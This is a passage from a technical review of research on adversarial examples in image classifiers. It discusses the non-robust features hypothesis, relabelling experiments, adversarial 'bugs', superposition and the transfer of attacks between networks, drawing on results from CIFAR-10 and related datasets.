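Engstrom and colleagues give a similar example, in which a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and an attack can move it by 0.1. If the target labels are chosen at random, the attack raises the feature's correlation with the new label from 0 to 0.1, and the classifier learns to tell cats from dogs correctly. If each image were given the opposite label, the correlation would be −0.9, and the classifier would learn to label cats as dogs.

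The shifted-target dataset applies this idea to ten classes. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call an ordinary frog a "horse" and fail a test with the true labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore tested the new network both with the true labels and with every test label shifted by one class. They also rebuilt both datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one.

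| Network attacked to build the dataset | Random targets, true test labels | Shifted targets, true test labels | Shifted targets, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With a standard network as the source, the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of test pictures and the class it had been taught to associate with the visible shapes for 16.2%. When the two kinds of feature conflicted, it therefore followed the non-robust features nearly three times as often as the visible shapes. It gave another class for the remaining 40%, which suggests that the conflict also hurt its performance.

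The second row is a useful control. An adversarially trained network relies mostly on robust features, and a budget of 0.5 is too small to reverse them. The new network therefore learned the visible shapes along with their shifted labels, and scored 65.5% on the shifted test and 5.8% on the ordinary one. (These are scores at the end of training. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was higher earlier on, but the experimenters had no legitimate way to stop at the best moment, because their validation pictures were mislabelled too.)

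### Robust-feature leakage

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from slight changes to robust features. Goh first trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten weighted sums of pixels, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, Goh could calculate their robustness to an L2 change of 0.25 exactly instead of estimating it with an attack. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the altered pictures and their wrong labels, with only these ten features as input.

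Trained on the random-target dataset, this classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures. Trained on the shifted-target dataset, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The argument about s and u predicts this pattern. Goh concluded that the random-target result needs caution, and that the explanation in terms of non-robust features is plausible for the shifted-target dataset.

Goh describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the paper's CIFAR-10 result for random targets is 63.3%. The 88% is probably a slip, since the closest figure, 87.9%, is for Restricted ImageNet in the next column of the same table, while Goh's other comparison figure, 44%, is for CIFAR-10. Correcting it makes Goh's point stronger, because 23.5 is 37% of 63.3 but only 27% of 88.

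Neither percentage is the share of the network's accuracy that comes from leakage. A classifier gets 10% by guessing, and the network may not have used the robust features that could support 23.5%. But ten linear features are a crude measure, and Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound. In the control with the adversarially trained network, the attack changed mainly robust features, and a full-sized network trained on the random-target pictures scored 25.2%. That is well short of 63.3%, so leakage probably explains part of the random-target result but not most of it.

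Engstrom and colleagues accept the finding and say that leakage was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target dataset. They still value the random-target result as evidence that networks can learn from data that looks mislabelled to people. The shifted-target result of 43.7% is the more reliable evidence for the claim about non-robust features.

### Is the second network just copying the first?

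In the same published discussion, Eric Wallace suggested instead that the relabelling experiments may be a form of distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one, usually by using the old model's outputs as labels. The first network determines both the direction of every change and the label that goes with it, so the second network may be reconstructing the first, with the altered pictures serving only to transmit information about it. This certainly happens with linear models. A linear model with d inputs can be recovered from its outputs on d + 1 random points, and the points need not resemble real data.

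Wallace supported this interpretation by training networks on pictures that another model had mislabelled. The networks did reasonably well on correctly labelled test pictures. Wallace also taught a network to recognise MNIST digits by training it on clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the experiments also work when the two have different architectures. The architectures that learn most from the shifted-target dataset are also the ones that transferred attacks fool most often. The second network could be copying the first one's features, as their own hypothesis holds. If the first network's fragile features were useless on ordinary photographs, copies of them would be too. They also doubt the comparison with linear models, because neural networks are far more flexible. Other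 researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

The reply seems right about what the second network must have learned. But Wallace's examples show that learning from wrong labels is not, by itself, evidence of non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain one example by supposing that the first model associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass "frog". The new model then learns this association, which is often correct. A green background is hardly a non-robust feature, since an attacker would have to change the image a lot to remove it. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on both the small perturbation budget and the shifted labels, and Wallace's experiments have neither.

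Later theory describes this copying more precisely. In the simplest linear case, training makes the weights proportional to the average of y·x, and so to the sum of one class's images minus the sum of the other's. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the weight vector, so every perturbation is a faint combination of all the training images, with a sign that depends on the target class.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something similar for networks with one hidden layer. For a picture with target label t = ±1, the perturbation is

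$$\eta = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

where the sum runs over the training pictures and each weight λ is positive. When a second network trains on the relabelled pictures, its decision about a new picture depends on the sum of two terms. One comes from the mislabelled pictures themselves. The other is the first network's decision function, multiplied by ε and divided by a constant. If the targets are random, the first term mostly cancels out as the dataset grows, so the two networks give the same answer except on pictures that closely resemble a few of the training pictures.

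This proof requires nearly orthogonal training pictures, meaning that almost no two resemble each other. It also requires a budget of the order of √(d/N), where N is the number of training pictures. Practical L2 budgets are of the order of √d, which is more than 200 times larger for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

The same three researchers soon removed both conditions. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allow any distribution of data, any budget, and an ordinary one-step gradient attack. In exchange, they assume a network so wide that training barely moves any individual weight. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of a picture x_n is then parallel to

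$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

Here T is the training time, and Φ is a positive number that is larger when two pictures are more alike. The sum grows with T and with the square root of the number of inputs, while the remainder ξ stays small, so the perturbation reflects the training data more closely when training is long and the pictures are large. The two networks provably agree about a new picture if a simplified version of each network puts it clearly on one side of its decision boundary and the two simplified versions agree.

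The required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that means more than nine million hidden units, before constants or logarithmic factors. This requirement is probably pessimistic, because about 100 units were enough in experiments on 100-dimensional Gaussian data. A more serious limitation, which Kumano and colleagues acknowledge, is that the features in the theorem are the raw training images. Deep networks build more abstract features, and attacks presumably exploit those.

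These theorems explain why a second network can learn from perturbations, but they are little evidence about whether the features it learns are fragile. In the first of the two papers, Kumano and colleagues expressly set aside the question of whether the features are robust, and both papers' most detailed results use random targets, where even robust features can leak. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) addresses fragility more directly, proving that gradient descent on its idealised data learns mainly the non-robust feature of each class. This supports the account of Ilyas and colleagues as a description of how training could go.

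### Repeating the experiment

The first of the two papers by Kumano and colleagues also repeats the relabelling experiments, with other networks, datasets and norms. Their random targets exclude the true class, so no picture keeps its correct label. The L0 attack, which the original experiments did not include, changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot. The scores are accuracies on ordinary test pictures:

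| Dataset | L2, random | L2, shifted | L∞, random | L∞, shifted | L0, random | L0, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 54.9% | 16.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 1.31% |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 0.71% |

On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, the shifted-target score, which is the most important number in the debate, is within a point of the original 43.7%. The random-target score is much higher than the original 63.3%, even without the one picture in ten that kept its true label.

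The other rows show how much the result depends on the data and the attack. For MNIST with the L∞ norm, accuracy is 89.1% with random targets and about chance with shifted targets. These perturbations clearly contain information about the classes, but the network didn't use it to get the right answer when it conflicted with the visible digit. So the stronger claim, that networks follow fragile features even when visible ones conflict with them, is well supported for CIFAR-10 but has weaker or no support for simpler images.

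Kumano and colleagues also trained a new network on perturbations added to random noise instead of photographs. Their theory predicts that this should work even better, since noise contains no visible object to mislead the network. On artificial data with 10,000 inputs, the network reached 99% accuracy. It scored between 26% and 33% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that noise is too unlike photographs for the network to learn anything that carries over. Whatever the reason, the CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit well with the idea that a perturbation is simply a faint image of its target class. On that dataset, what a network can learn from a perturbation seems to depend on the photograph it was added to.

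### Other ways of learning from pictures

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features are useful only in a narrow sense. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training pictures of one class so that a classifier learns to respond to it. The pattern predicts the label but is unrelated to what the picture shows. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under many learning methods, not only when a network trains on labels.

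Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures. In contrastive learning, an encoder learns to give similar outputs to two altered copies of a picture. In masked image modelling, a network learns to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained each kind of model on robust and non-robust datasets, then trained a single linear layer on top of it with the same dataset's labels and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary pictures.

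For CIFAR-10, the lowest of these ratios across all the methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust dataset gave a ratio of 0.645 with supervised learning (ordinary training on labels) but 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning. The robust dataset gave 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 with the same three methods.

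Non-robust features from label-free models also tend to be less useful to models trained in other ways. Li and colleagues used label-free models to build non-robust CIFAR-10 datasets, starting from noise. On the dataset built from a contrastive model, a contrastive learner reached 60.02%, a supervised network 18.71% and a masked-image model 10.09%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of learning.

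The experiments show that classifiers trained by different methods learn different fragile patterns. The word "shortcut" is fair if it means a pattern that helps with one task and carries little other information about the picture. But unlike planted backdoor patterns, these patterns must be present in ordinary test pictures, because classifiers trained on the shifted-target dataset do well on those pictures. A classifier that had learned only a planted pattern would fail on them.

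The low ratios may also have a fairly simple cause. Li and colleagues made their main non-robust datasets by changing random photographs within a small budget, so each picture still plainly shows its original object. Training without labels therefore favours features of that object over the faint pattern added to it. The linear layer is then trained to predict labels from features of the visible objects, which are unrelated to the labels. On this reading, the ratios measure whether a method detects the faint pattern without labels, so they don't contradict the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which is about classifiers that learn from labels.

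A more direct challenge comes from a case in which the relabelling experiment failed. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied drone detectors small enough to run on cheap devices. A one-class classifier has to recognise one kind of object and reject everything else, including kinds it has never seen. Each detector had an encoder already trained on ImageNet, which they left unchanged, and a small classifier, which they trained on 328 pictures of drones and 328 of birds and airliners.

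They then gave each picture a random label, "drone" or "not drone", altered it until the detector predicted that label, and trained a new classifier on the results. They scored the new classifiers by average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every drone above everything else. On unseen pictures altered in the same way, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, random guessing would score 0.50. The classifiers trained using the detectors with MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 encoders scored above 0.99, and the one trained using the detector with an EfficientNetB0 encoder scored 0.496. Lau and colleagues take this to mean that the first two detectors had useful non-robust features and the third did not. Neither the encoder's size nor the detector's robustness made a consistent difference.

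The new classifiers did worse on ordinary pictures, a test closer to what Ilyas and colleagues did. With a budget of 0.5, all three scored between 0.034 and 0.039, about the same as random guessing (0.035). Two of them had learned patterns from altered pictures almost perfectly, but those patterns did not help them find real drones. One would expect this result if the attacks had exploited flaws in the detectors rather than predictive patterns in the data.

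The study is weak evidence against the CIFAR-10 result because its conditions were unusual. Lau and colleagues needed an L∞ budget of 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, because weaker attacks had little effect. The training set was tiny, and the new classifiers could not learn their own features because the encoder was fixed. The study does show that the relabelling experiment can fail, which makes its success on CIFAR-10 more informative.

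## Are some adversarial examples flaws of a single model rather than features of the data?

The shifted-target result shows that ordinary PGD examples contain patterns that help a new network recognise real photographs. Other adversarial examples might instead be adversarial bugs, which exploit an accident of one network's training, such as a fold in its decision boundary that a retrained copy would not have. The difference matters for defence because better training might remove bugs, whereas training for accuracy rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label.

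### Fooling one network and sparing the others

Nakkiran set out to make bugs on purpose. A normal targeted attack on a picture of a dog might make it slightly bluer if the target label is "airplane", because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. That change adds a real feature of the target class. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more CIFAR-10 networks with the same design as the attacked one, each from a different random starting point, and added their loss to the attack:

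$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here f is the attacked network, t the target label and y the correct label. The attacker minimises the sum, so the altered picture x′ has to fool f while the other ten networks still classify it correctly. Making the dog bluer would no longer help, because it would also make the other networks more likely to classify the picture as an aeroplane.

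Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that was not among the ten, then used them to repeat the shifted-target experiment. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Classifier trained on the examples: true labels | Same classifier: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
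| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

At least for the network tested, nearly every CIFAR-10 image has an adversarial example within the usual perturbation budget that exploits a flaw of the model rather than a feature of the data. These examples almost never transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them learns to associate the visible shapes with the shifted labels.

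The 2.5% accuracy is hard to interpret because the extra term has two effects. It discourages features of the target class, and it rewards the attacker for strengthening features of the correct class, which are paired with the shifted label in the new dataset. The second effect alone would push accuracy on the true labels below the 10% expected from guessing, even if some weak features of the target class remained.

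Random targets make a cleaner test because the original class then gives almost no information about the new label, so even a faint trace of the target class should help the new classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, the new classifier scored 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD examples. The bugs seem to contain almost nothing that a new network can use.

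In the control rows for Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ examples, the new classifier followed the visible shapes more often than the fragile patterns (40.4% against 23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite preference with their smaller L2 budget. Both results show that PGD examples contain useful features, but which kind the classifier follows when they conflict evidently depends on the set-up.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. Their thesis is that useful non-robust features cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not end it. They add that Nakkiran's dataset fits a trend in their own data, in which a new network learns most from the examples that transfer well. The reply answers the objection, but the original paper's title suggests the stronger claim, and Nakkiran reports that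 many people had understood the paper that way.

### Vulnerability without fragile features

Nakkiran's second argument is an artificial problem, "adversarial squares", in which an ordinary network becomes fragile although the data have no fragile direction. This addresses the possible objection that bugs appear only when someone searches for them with a special loss.

Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and either all white (pixel values near +1) or all black (near −1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and one picture in ten has the wrong label. A classifier that averages the values identifies the colour correctly even if an attacker can change each value by almost 0.9.

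Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture.

Any two white squares differ by at most 0.2 in each number. If a network has memorised one white square as "black", then every other white square lies within 0.2 of a point that the network classifies as "black". Fitting the wrong labels therefore reduces the largest safe budget from nearly 0.9 to less than 0.2, whatever the network's design. The measured figure is twenty times smaller again. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network has to fit about a thousand exceptions that closely resemble correctly labelled pictures, so its output must change steeply over short distances. Without the pixel noise, all white squares would be identical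 and the network could not memorise any exceptions.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the example and note that standard networks stay robust on these squares as long as there is no label noise or overfitting.

Theory suggests that the effect is general. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that any classifier that fits every training label has a large error under attack if some of those labels are wrong. The result holds for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies a case in which the true rule is robust, and shows that fitting the noise still makes the error under attack grow very large, even when it does no harm on ordinary inputs.

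It is less clear how much of this applies to real photographs. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled pictures in both MNIST and CIFAR, and found that adversarially trained networks predict a different label for some of them instead of memorising the incorrect one. But removing the noisy labels was not enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* reports that human labelling mistakes do less damage than random ones. Label noise does cause bugs, but it is unlikely to be the main reason CIFAR-10 classifiers are fragile.

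### How often does an ordinary attack find a bug?

Crawford and colleagues measured how many ordinary PGD examples are bugs. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' output probabilities. Copies trained on the same data tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so an attack that changes those patterns should also change the copies' average answer, while an attack that exploits a quirk of one network should not.

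They compare the average output before the attack, P, with the average output after it, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. In its usual form this is

$$JS(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_c P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{M_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q_c\ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}}\,,\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where the sums run over the classes. The distance is zero when P and Q are identical. Crawford and colleagues then divide it by the average distance between two ordinary pictures, one from the original class and one from the class the attacker wants. They call the result JS_Δ. A value near 1 means that, to the copies, the altered picture differs from the original as much as a real picture of the other class would. A value near 0 indicates a bug.

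Suppose there are two classes, and the copies give a typical cat a 95% probability of being a cat and a typical dog 5%. The distance between those outputs is about 0.70. If an attack lowers the cat's probability from 95% to 90%, the distance is about 0.07 and JS_Δ is about 0.10. JS_Δ stays below 0.01 only if the probability falls by less than half a percentage point.

Crawford and colleagues attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of targeted PGD under the L∞ norm. They counted only successful attacks, and used three cut-offs:

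| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with JS_Δ below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Share with JS_Δ below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Share with JS_Δ below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Network's accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

At the smallest budget, bugs make up between a quarter and two-thirds of the successful attacks, depending on the cut-off. At the usual budget of 8/255, they have almost disappeared. Bugs also become rarer on SVHN as the budget grows, but more slowly. The share below 0.10 falls from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255.

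Nakkiran found a bug for 98.6% of pictures at 8/255, so the 0.2% does not mean that bugs are rare at that budget. PGD normally keeps lowering the loss for the target label after it has fooled the network. With a larger budget, it will probably change features that it did not need to change. The table therefore shows how PGD uses its budget more than which weaknesses the network has.

Crawford and colleagues used data augmentation as a second test of whether a low JS_Δ identifies a different kind of example. They had trained their network on pictures with random flips, crops, small rotations and changes of colour, which encourages it to rely on patterns that survive those changes. They then applied the same random changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples still had the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9% of the examples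 made with Nakkiran's method. Of the latter, 85.7% went back to the correct label. Unlike learned features, the bugs depend on the exact position and value of the pixels.

This is good evidence that the two extremes differ, but weaker evidence about the middle of the scale, because the non-transferring examples came from an attack designed to produce them, not from PGD runs that happened to score low. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous spectrum and warn that the measure could fail where training runs vary a lot.

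The measure tests whether copies of a network respond alike, so it would count a flaw that training produces in every copy as a feature of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li's "dense mixtures" could be such a flaw. If "bug" means any weakness that doesn't reflect a predictive pattern, the table may understate the share of bugs.

### Bugs and sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the attacker's label around individual examples. The bugs sat in narrow pits, where a small step in a random direction raised the loss steeply. The loss was about as smooth around examples that changed the copies' answer as it was around ordinary pictures.

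That suggested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) as a remedy. SAM is a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It uses the min-max formula of adversarial training, but perturbs the parameters instead of the picture. Yihao Zhang and colleagues had found in 2024 that SAM makes networks slightly more robust without lowering their ordinary accuracy, and suggested that it does so by encouraging robust features.

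Crawford and colleagues find otherwise. The next table gives the accuracy under attack, followed by the share of successful attacks with JS_Δ below 0.10, for CIFAR-10 networks trained in three other ways:

| Budget | SAM | Adversarial training | Standard training on a robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 79.1%; 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 7.5%; 16.2% | – | 42.2%; 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7%; 3.8% | 78.8%; 42.8% | 9.3%; 30.9% |
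| 8/255 | 0.6%; 0.2% | 61.6%; 36.6% | 2.0%; 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 14.2%; 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 1.4%; 3.5% | – |

SAM cut the share of bugs by more than half at each of the first three budgets. It raised accuracy by 12.6 points at 1/255, but the gain had disappeared by 5/255. To measure the features separately, attacks were computed from the copies' gradients, so that only shared patterns could help. The smallest change that fooled the network averaged 0.013 in the L∞ norm, or about 3 steps out of 255, with or without SAM, compared with 0.051, or 13 steps, for an adversarially trained network. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before.

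Adversarial training protects against both bugs and attacks that exploit features. Crawford and colleagues describe it as protecting against bugs, which is true in that few small attacks of any kind succeed. Among the attacks that do succeed on CIFAR-10, however, the share of bugs is higher than for a standard network at the same perturbation budget (42.8% against 14.5% at 5/255). That makes sense if the features have become much harder for an attack to change.

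### What a robust dataset leaves in

The last column of the table is relevant to why a network trained on a robust dataset is less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make that dataset. In this replication, their robustness at 8/255 is 2.0% and 61.6% respectively. If part of this gap comes from the model, as Li and colleagues argued, bugs are the obvious candidate for the cause.

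But at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on this network had a JS_Δ below 0.10. Most of them changed patterns that the copies shared, so the network must have learned non-robust features from a dataset that was meant to exclude them. To check this, Crawford and colleagues used this network as a filter too, to build a second robust dataset. The new pictures looked like their starting photographs rather than the class on their labels, as the pictures in a non-robust dataset do.

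Their explanation is that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones. An adversarially trained network combines fragile patterns in a way that resists attack. Its images contain those patterns, but standard training doesn't force a new network to combine them in the same way. A feature's robustness would then depend on the network that computes it as well as on the data. Bugs may still explain part of the gap at smaller budgets, since they account for up to 40.3% of successful attacks at 3/255.

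### Superposition: a flaw that many networks share

Superposition is a proposed cause of vulnerability that fits neither category neatly. A layer with n units produces n numbers, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the insides of networks often suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets the directions overlap slightly, and this is superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i (of length 1), then reading off feature j gives

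$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\, (v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Interference, the sum of the other features' effects on feature j, stays small on ordinary pictures because only a few features are active at a time. An attacker can choose a combination of features that no ordinary picture contains. Suppose feature j overlaps with each of 400 others by 0.1 or −0.1. If ten of them are active at strength 1 and the signs are random, the interference is typically about 0.3. If the attacker instead changes all 400 by 0.05, each in the direction that adds to the interference, the interference is 2.

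*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested the idea, in small networks that compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this into a general explanation of adversarial examples. They argue that perturbations look like noise because they change many unrelated features that overlap with the one the attacker is targeting. They also argue that adversarial training reduces accuracy because a model must reduce superposition to become robust, and can then represent fewer features.

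According to the feature account, a pattern's fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget. If superposition is responsible, fragility also depends on how the network stores the pattern, so a wider layer could remove the fragility even if the data stayed the same. We should also be able to use the overlaps between stored features to predict which unrelated features an attack will disturb. Neither prediction follows from the feature account.

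In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task where they could recompute the true label after any change to the inputs. Each class has its own block of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into m numbers and then scores k classes. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the true label. With m = 2 and k = 8, accuracy under attack was 11.1%. The number of classes alone cannot explain the drop, since a network with m = 5 and k = 10 kept 87.2%.

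They also derive the best attack from class j to class k:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where W_e is the compressing matrix and w_k is the direction from which the network reads class k. PGD found nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). That is less impressive than it sounds. In a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD would follow with or without superposition. The experiments that change the width are much better evidence.

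The account also gives a reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred. These weaknesses come from compression, but because they recur across networks, the measure of Crawford and colleagues would probably count them as features.

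For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They then compared how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target with what the overlaps predict. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As the penalty rose, the network used fewer dimensions and the correlation grew from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition therefore shapes how attacks on image classifiers affect these other classes mainly when the network has few dimensions or uses few. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition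 is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it does in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. But vulnerability did not depend only on the total amount of superposition. It dipped when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, which lets the network cancel much of the interference, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

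Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so for ImageNet Gorton and Lewis used a proxy. They measured how accurately a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, could rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time. It was more accurate for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for a standard one, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also counted active features in the last stage of the network, where PGD raised the average from 126 to 351. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a result that the width needed to read every feature accurately with one linear map grows almost with the square of the number active at once. As a rough guide, 2.8 times as many active features would need nearly eight times the width. However, FGSM barely changed the count in that stage (128), so fooling a network may not require activating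 many more features.

Another possible explanation for the autoencoder result is that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, as the feature account predicts, and storing fewer features takes less superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues for this explanation. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the weak ones at every setting, even where standard training kept all 100 features.

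The design made that outcome very likely. The strong features could reach 6 and the weak ones only 0.2, while the attacker's budget was about 1, a tenth of the average length of the whole input. An attacker could therefore change any weak feature by several times its maximum value. The experiment shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not which one describes real networks.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report evidence against the simple prediction. They also use sparse autoencoders, but estimate an effective number of features from how evenly the total activation is spread across features. Adversarial training raised that number, up to doubling it, when the task was easy for the size of the network, as with two classes of digits. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it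 fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest layers.

So a network can become more robust while storing more features per unit. Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result might still be consistent with this, because 1,000 classes are a lot for a ResNet-18 to represent, and Bereska and colleagues find reductions when capacity is scarce. Both measurements depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features. Even accurate counts do not show which features overlap, and the toy networks suggest that the arrangement of features matters as much as their number.

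## Why does an adversarial example made on one model fool another?

Ordinary adversarial examples often fool a second network, even one with a different design, whereas Nakkiran's deliberately made bugs almost never do. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to non-robust features, which they also hold responsible for vulnerability. These features come from the data, so two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same ones. An attacker reverses such a feature in the picture itself, so the change also misleads any other network that uses the feature in a similar way.

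Florian Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that the directions in which one model is vulnerable overlap considerably with those of another. Ilyas and colleagues later suggested that the overlapping directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use.

For linear models the argument is exact. Suppose the surrogate weights the pixels by a vector w_F and the target by w_G. The strongest L2 attack on the surrogate moves the picture a distance ε along the line of w_F, which shifts the target's score by

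$$\varepsilon\,\|w_G\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. An attack made directly on the target would shift its score by ε‖w_G‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the attack's strength that survives the transfer. It is 1 if the two models weight the pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they rely on unrelated patterns. At cos θ = 0.3, the attacker needs more than three times the budget for the same effect.

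### A test on five architectures

To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the shifted-target dataset, whose perturbations they had made on a standard ResNet-50. For each architecture, they compared the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures with how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often.

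At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second network gave the attacker's chosen label, and found the same trend. This check is useful because some architectures might make errors under almost any perturbation, which would not explain errors towards one particular class.

With only five points, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% level of significance. Even an observed correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.99. The architectures are also not a random sample, and those most like a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some reason other than shared features. I therefore read the result as a prediction that could have failed and did not, rather than as an estimate of how much transfer the shared features cause.

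### Do the two models make the same mistake?

If two networks share features, the second should tend to give the same wrong label as the first. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. They chose 2,000 test pictures that all their models classified correctly, attacked a surrogate, and kept the examples that fooled it. A target model shown these examples could give the correct label, the surrogate's wrong label (a same mistake) or another wrong label (a different mistake). If the target chose its wrong labels at random, one in nine of its mistakes would be the same as the surrogate's.

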